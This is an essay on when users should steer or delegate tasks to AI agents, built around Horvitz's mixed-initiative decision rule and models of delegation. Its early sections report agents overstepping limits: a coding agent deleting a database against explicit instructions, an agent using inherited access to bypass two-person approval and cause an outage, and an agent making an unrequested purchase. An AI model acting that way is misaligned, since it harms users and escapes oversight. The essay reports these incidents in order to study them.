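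Other people can make an action irreversible too. An agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. Similarly, recalling an email doesn't help if the recipient has already read it.

Designers can make undo possible by having the agent save a copy before editing, as Eager's later version did, or draft a message instead of sending it. Whether a command is safe can also depend on the circumstances. For example, Anthropic's automated check looks for unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

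Undoing an agent's changes takes effort, even when the undo works perfectly. One programmer in Mittal and colleagues' survey described reviewing everything an agent had changed, discarding it all and making the small correction by hand. Undoing an early mistake may also remove good work that came after it, and users have to notice a mistake before they can undo it.

### Controls between delegation and shutdown

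Wang and colleagues found 12 kinds of failure in their 695 incidents, and an incident could involve more than one. In 261 incidents, agents went beyond what users thought they had delegated. In 152, mistakes went unnoticed until they had affected later actions or other people. In 81, users couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent. Attempts to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed in 42. In 42 incidents, not necessarily the same ones, the people affected had no effective way to repair the damage.

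They conclude that users could hand over authority but had few ways to limit it without switching the system off. Figma disabled an entire design feature when it kept producing copies of Apple's weather app. When a smart speaker began blasting music at 2 a.m. in an empty flat in Germany, the owner couldn't stop it from his phone, and police had to go in and unplug it.

The incidents collected by Wang and colleagues show that many people needed a control they didn't have. But a collection of incidents makes such controls look rarer than they are, because news outlets don't report when a pause button works. Magentic-UI and Cocoa, for example, both offer such controls. The collection also can't show which controls work best, because it puts agents whose users approved a plan in the same category as agents whose users saw only a final summary.

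Written prohibitions are worth including, but they aren't enough on their own. Agents nearly always obeyed them in Huang and colleagues' experiment, though a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions, whereas it can't use access it doesn't have.

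Limiting access works only if the agent doesn't inherit its user's permissions. An Amazon coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve certain changes. The agent took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

For many everyday tasks, users can set a simple limit on what the agent may do. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had been able to search but not pay, it could only have given him a list. The householder could likewise let an agent design layouts but not let it book the handyman until they have seen a layout on a photograph of the wall.

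## How can a user decide between steering and delegating?

A user can compare what delegating would save if the system got the job right with the harm it would do if the system got it wrong. The more harm a mistake would do, the surer the user needs to be that the system will get it right. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, expressed this idea as a formula two years after Shneiderman and Maes's debate. He wrote it to determine when software should step in, but a user can also apply it when deciding whether to delegate.

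### Horvitz's rule

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated how likely they were to want an appointment in their calendar. It could fill in the appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the average values of acting and waiting are:

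acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The program should act if acting has the higher value. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

The benefit is how much better acting is than waiting if the user wants the appointment, and the harm is how much worse acting is than waiting if they don't.

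Suppose opening the calendar saves the user 10 seconds if they want it and wastes 30 if they don't, because it breaks their concentration. The program should open it only if p, the probability that they want it, is above 30/40, or 75%. If the user isn't busy and an unwanted calendar wastes only 5 seconds, the threshold falls to 5/15, or about 33%.

The program can also ask the user. If answering takes 2 seconds, asking saves the busy user 8 seconds when they want the appointment and wastes 2 when they don't. The program should then do nothing if the chance that they want it is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and about 93%, and act if it is higher. LookOut let users set these two thresholds themselves. Horvitz also wanted software to do less when it was uncertain, so if LookOut couldn't determine which day a meeting was on, it showed the whole week.

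### The same rule for a user

For the user, acting means delegating, waiting means doing the job by hand, and p is the chance that they would accept the system's result. In an example with invented numbers, a householder has a few photographs to hang on the landing, a smaller job than the living room. Hanging them by hand takes 15 minutes. Writing a request takes 2 minutes, checking the result takes 3, and repairing a wrong result takes 30, because the householder must take the frames down, fill the holes and start again.

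If the agent gets it right, the householder spends 5 minutes instead of 15, a benefit of 10. If it gets it wrong, they spend 35 instead of 15, a harm of 20. Delegating therefore saves time on average if the chance of a right result is above 20/30, or two thirds. The same rule can be written as:

delegate if p > 1 − (time by hand − time to write − time to check) / time to repair

The agent's own working time doesn't count if the householder can do something else meanwhile. The threshold moves when the circumstances change:

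| Change to the example | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 10/30 | 67% |
| Half the errors go unnoticed, each at a loss worth 60 minutes | 1 − 10/45 | 78% |
| One request serves ten walls, and the householder checks each and notices every error | 1 − 11.8/30 | 61% |
| The householder's own work goes wrong one time in five and takes 10 minutes to fix | 1 − 12/30 | 60% |
| A preview lets them fix any mistake in 5 minutes before the agent drills | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 minutes at most | None |

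The last row shows why reversible work is much easier to delegate. Even if the agent were wrong every time, the householder would spend 10 minutes instead of 15. Asking for a preview may therefore help more than finding a slightly better agent.

Checking helps little if it misses many errors. In the second row, the householder loses an average of 45 minutes to each error. Without checking, they would save the 3 minutes it takes but lose 60 to each error, and the threshold would rise only from 77.8% to 78.3%. A check that caught every error would lower the threshold to 67%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that a small difference in someone's ability to spot errors can change whether their best choice is to work by hand, delegate with checks or delegate without them.

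A user who skips checking an agent's work can look more efficient than one who checks it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) imagines two analysts who get the same AI-written brief containing two wrong figures. One finds and fixes them in 34 minutes, while the other reads the brief, likes it and finishes in 6. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People who overestimate an agent may well check less and miss errors too.

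Checking also limits how much time even a perfect agent can save. The householder can be at most three times as fast, because writing and checking take 5 of the original 15 minutes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much time professionals save when they try a model, review its work and do the job themselves if it isn't good enough. As Lijo reports, GPT-5 made them 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, and review time alone limited the speedup to 3.6 times. Current models should come closer to that limit. But the tasks had precise instructions and left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, so the estimate is weak evidence about tasks where the user's intentions are hard to put into words.

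### When the agent knows more but wants something else

Horvitz's rule needs a value for p but doesn't explain why an agent might do better or worse than the user. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) studies a similar choice, in which a manager can ask a better-informed subordinate for advice or let the subordinate decide. A subordinate with different aims will distort the advice, so the manager won't get all the subordinate's information. If the subordinate decides, the decision uses all that information but favors the subordinate's aims. Dessein found that the manager should delegate unless the two people's aims differ a lot compared with the manager's uncertainty.

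Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, give a simple version in which the loss is the square of the distance from the manager's ideal. If the subordinate always aims b too far, and the manager's uncertainty has variance σ², then:

loss from delegating = b²

average loss from deciding alone = σ²

Suppose a user needs to hang a photograph a certain distance from the window to avoid glare, and loss is the square of the error in centimetres. The user's guesses have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, so guessing has an average loss of 400. An agent can calculate the right spot but always goes 10 centimetres beyond it, for a loss of 100, so the user should delegate. If the agent went 30 centimetres beyond, its loss would be 900, and guessing would be better. If the agent could also give advice, the user would compare the agent's loss with the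 lower average loss from guessing after hearing the advice.

Some of this carries over to AI agents. They often know more than the user about facts, such as where the sun will fall in June. But they know less about the user's wishes, whereas Dessein's model assumes the manager's wishes are certain. An agent's choices can also be biased even if it has no interests of its own. Ellis and Huang trace the mismatch mainly to people's difficulty in stating what they want. A model's defaults can add to it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model's attitude to risk differs from the user's, a delegated choice follows the model's. The researchers were able to retrain a small model to follow a chosen attitude closely, so developers may be able to remove some of this bias.

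Dessein's argument against asking for advice applies less well to AI agents. It depends on an adviser who slants their advice to get their way, and an AI model may have no reason to do that. The householder can often ask where the glare will fall and then choose the spot themselves. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the manager worse off, unless the two sides' aims conflict severely. If an AI agent doesn't tailor its proposals to get them approved, the main drawback of a veto is that it takes up the user's attention. There could be exceptions. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers shopping agents that recommend more expensive products to users who seem richer, without assuming that the agents have any intent.

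The assumption that fits AI worst is that the manager knows how far the subordinate's aims differ from the manager's own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this unrealistic and treats the difference as uncertain. It proves that a user should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's values almost perfectly match the user's. Delegating one kind of decision can still make sense with a worse match, if the agent is accurate enough or can do things the user can't. The householder should therefore ask whether to trust the agent with glare, or with spacing, rather than whether to trust it in general.

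People also tend to overestimate how closely an AI's choices match their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people to make choices about money, risk and sharing, and to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also expected the model to choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better.

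This mistake can reverse the decision. Suppose an agent would hang the photograph where the average person would like it, 30 centimetres from where this householder wants it. Delegating would have a loss of 900, so guessing is better. But if the householder assumes the agent shares half of their unusual taste, they expect the photograph to be only 15 centimetres off, a loss of 225, so they delegate.

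### Which way to try first

The kind of intention affects both how likely a system is to get it right and how the user can tell whether it has. The table suggests where to start, based on the experiments with written goals, demonstrations, sketches, editing by hand and questions. Those experiments used different tasks, so the suggestions are not a tested procedure.

| Kind of intention | Try first | Test that it has worked | Sign to switch |
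|---|---|---|---|
| Nameable: a familiar style, a measurement, a prohibition | Write it down | Someone else could check every condition, and nothing unstated looks wrong | You start writing "a bit more" or "not quite": use a slider or your hands |
| Spatial: place, size, direction | Draw on a picture of the real thing | A preview puts the right objects in the right places | The system mistakes what an object is: add words. Small distances matter: move things yourself |
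| Procedural: a way of doing something | Demonstrate it, giving reasons aloud | The system handles a new and awkward case | Exceptions keep appearing: write rules for them |
| Recognised on sight | Compare several finished drafts, then adjust the best by hand | You still like it at full size, without having to argue yourself into it | Every draft is wrong in the same way: make a rough version yourself |
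| Still forming | Make rough, reversible versions by hand | Your choice is the same the next day | You keep making the same change: delegate that change |

Most jobs involve more than one row of the table, so a user doesn't have to choose one way of working for the whole job. For the living-room wall, the householder could write that the grandmother's portrait mustn't go in the bottom row, draw the rough outline of the group on a photograph of the wall, and adjust the spacing on the left by hand.

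Users who aren't sure which kind of intention they have can try writing down what would make them reject a result. If a stranger could use the list to check the wall, they can put their intention into words. If they start drawing in the air, they should probably sketch what they want. If they can't think of anything to write but have already rejected two layouts, they need to see more layouts.

### Steering one case before delegating the rest

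When a job has many similar parts, users can often do best by steering one part and delegating the others. Some of the mapmakers did this when they styled one layer by hand and asked the model to copy the style to another.

Doing one case by hand makes people notice requirements they would have left out of a request, and gives the system an example of a result they accept. It also shows them how long the work takes, which they need to know to use Horvitz's rule.

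Doing the first task by hand as an example can take little extra effort. Suppose the householder has ten walls like the landing, and a written request alone would give the right result on 70% of them. Delegating a wall then takes an average of 12 minutes of checking and repairs, so hanging the first one by hand takes only 3 minutes longer. If that example raised the success rate on the other nine walls from 70% to just 72%, it would save more than 5 minutes of repairs, and raising the rate to 90% would save 54 minutes.

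The householder should also let the agent finish one wall before it starts the other eight, because the same misunderstanding could spoil them all. A trial is useful even without an example. Suppose the householder sends only a written request, and the agent will get either all ten walls right or all ten wrong. If the first wall is wrong, the householder repairs it and hangs the other nine by hand, which brings the total to 170 minutes, compared with 150 for doing everything by hand. If it is right, the whole job takes 32 minutes. Trying one wall therefore saves time on average if the request has more than about a 14% chance of being right, far below the 61% in the earlier table.

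The choice of first case matters, as it did for SMARTedit. The agent learns more from a wall with a light switch or a sloping ceiling than from a blank one, provided the householder says which choices the switch or slope forced.

The reverse order, delegating a draft and then steering the details, suits a single large job that is tedious to start and easy to adjust. Most people in the study of the Tokyo model worked this way when they could choose freely. This order is riskier for someone who is still working out what they want, because they may fixate on the draft.

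### When the rule doesn't work

Horvitz's program estimated p with a model trained on about 1,000 emails, but a user usually has only an impression of it. Ellis and Huang found that 82% of people chose the AI they expected to predict their choices at least as well as the other AI, but these expectations were often wrong.

Keeping a record of results helps, but slowly. By a standard statistical formula that Lijo uses, the householder would need eight right results in a row to be 95% confident that the chance of a right result is above two thirds, and twelve to be confident that it is above 78%. The formula works only if the jobs are alike and the householder notices every error. The householder needs less confidence to try a small, reversible job, and a bad estimate does little harm when the true chance is near the threshold. For example, if the true chance is 60%, delegating the landing takes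 an average of 17 minutes instead of 15.

Users can't safely leave the decision to the agent either. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models 156 situations in which they could act, ask or refuse. Putting the same question in a different but equivalent way changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points, and every model asked less often when it had to carry out the task than when it only judged a proposed action. But the models followed explicit rules almost perfectly. A user who knows that drilling needs approval should therefore write "Ask me before you drill" instead of trusting the agent to recognize the risk.

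Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If the agent might throw away the only print of a photograph, the householder can't sensibly count that loss as 60 minutes. They should keep the print out of the agent's reach, whatever the value of p.

If a user hasn't decided what they want, p has no settled value, because they might reject a layout today and choose it tomorrow. Trying things out is then part of the job, and the time it takes isn't necessarily wasted.

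The rule also treats all time spent working by hand as time lost, which is wrong for people who value doing the work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), software developers gave their reasons for not using an agent. 59% said doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said correcting the agent would take more effort. The formula covers both reasons, but it leaves out a third, given by 51%, which was wanting to understand the problem or practise a skill. Users can allow for this by subtracting the value they place on the activity, in minutes, from the time it takes. If the householder enjoys hanging pictures enough to count the 15 minutes as only 5, delegating would have to work every time to break even.
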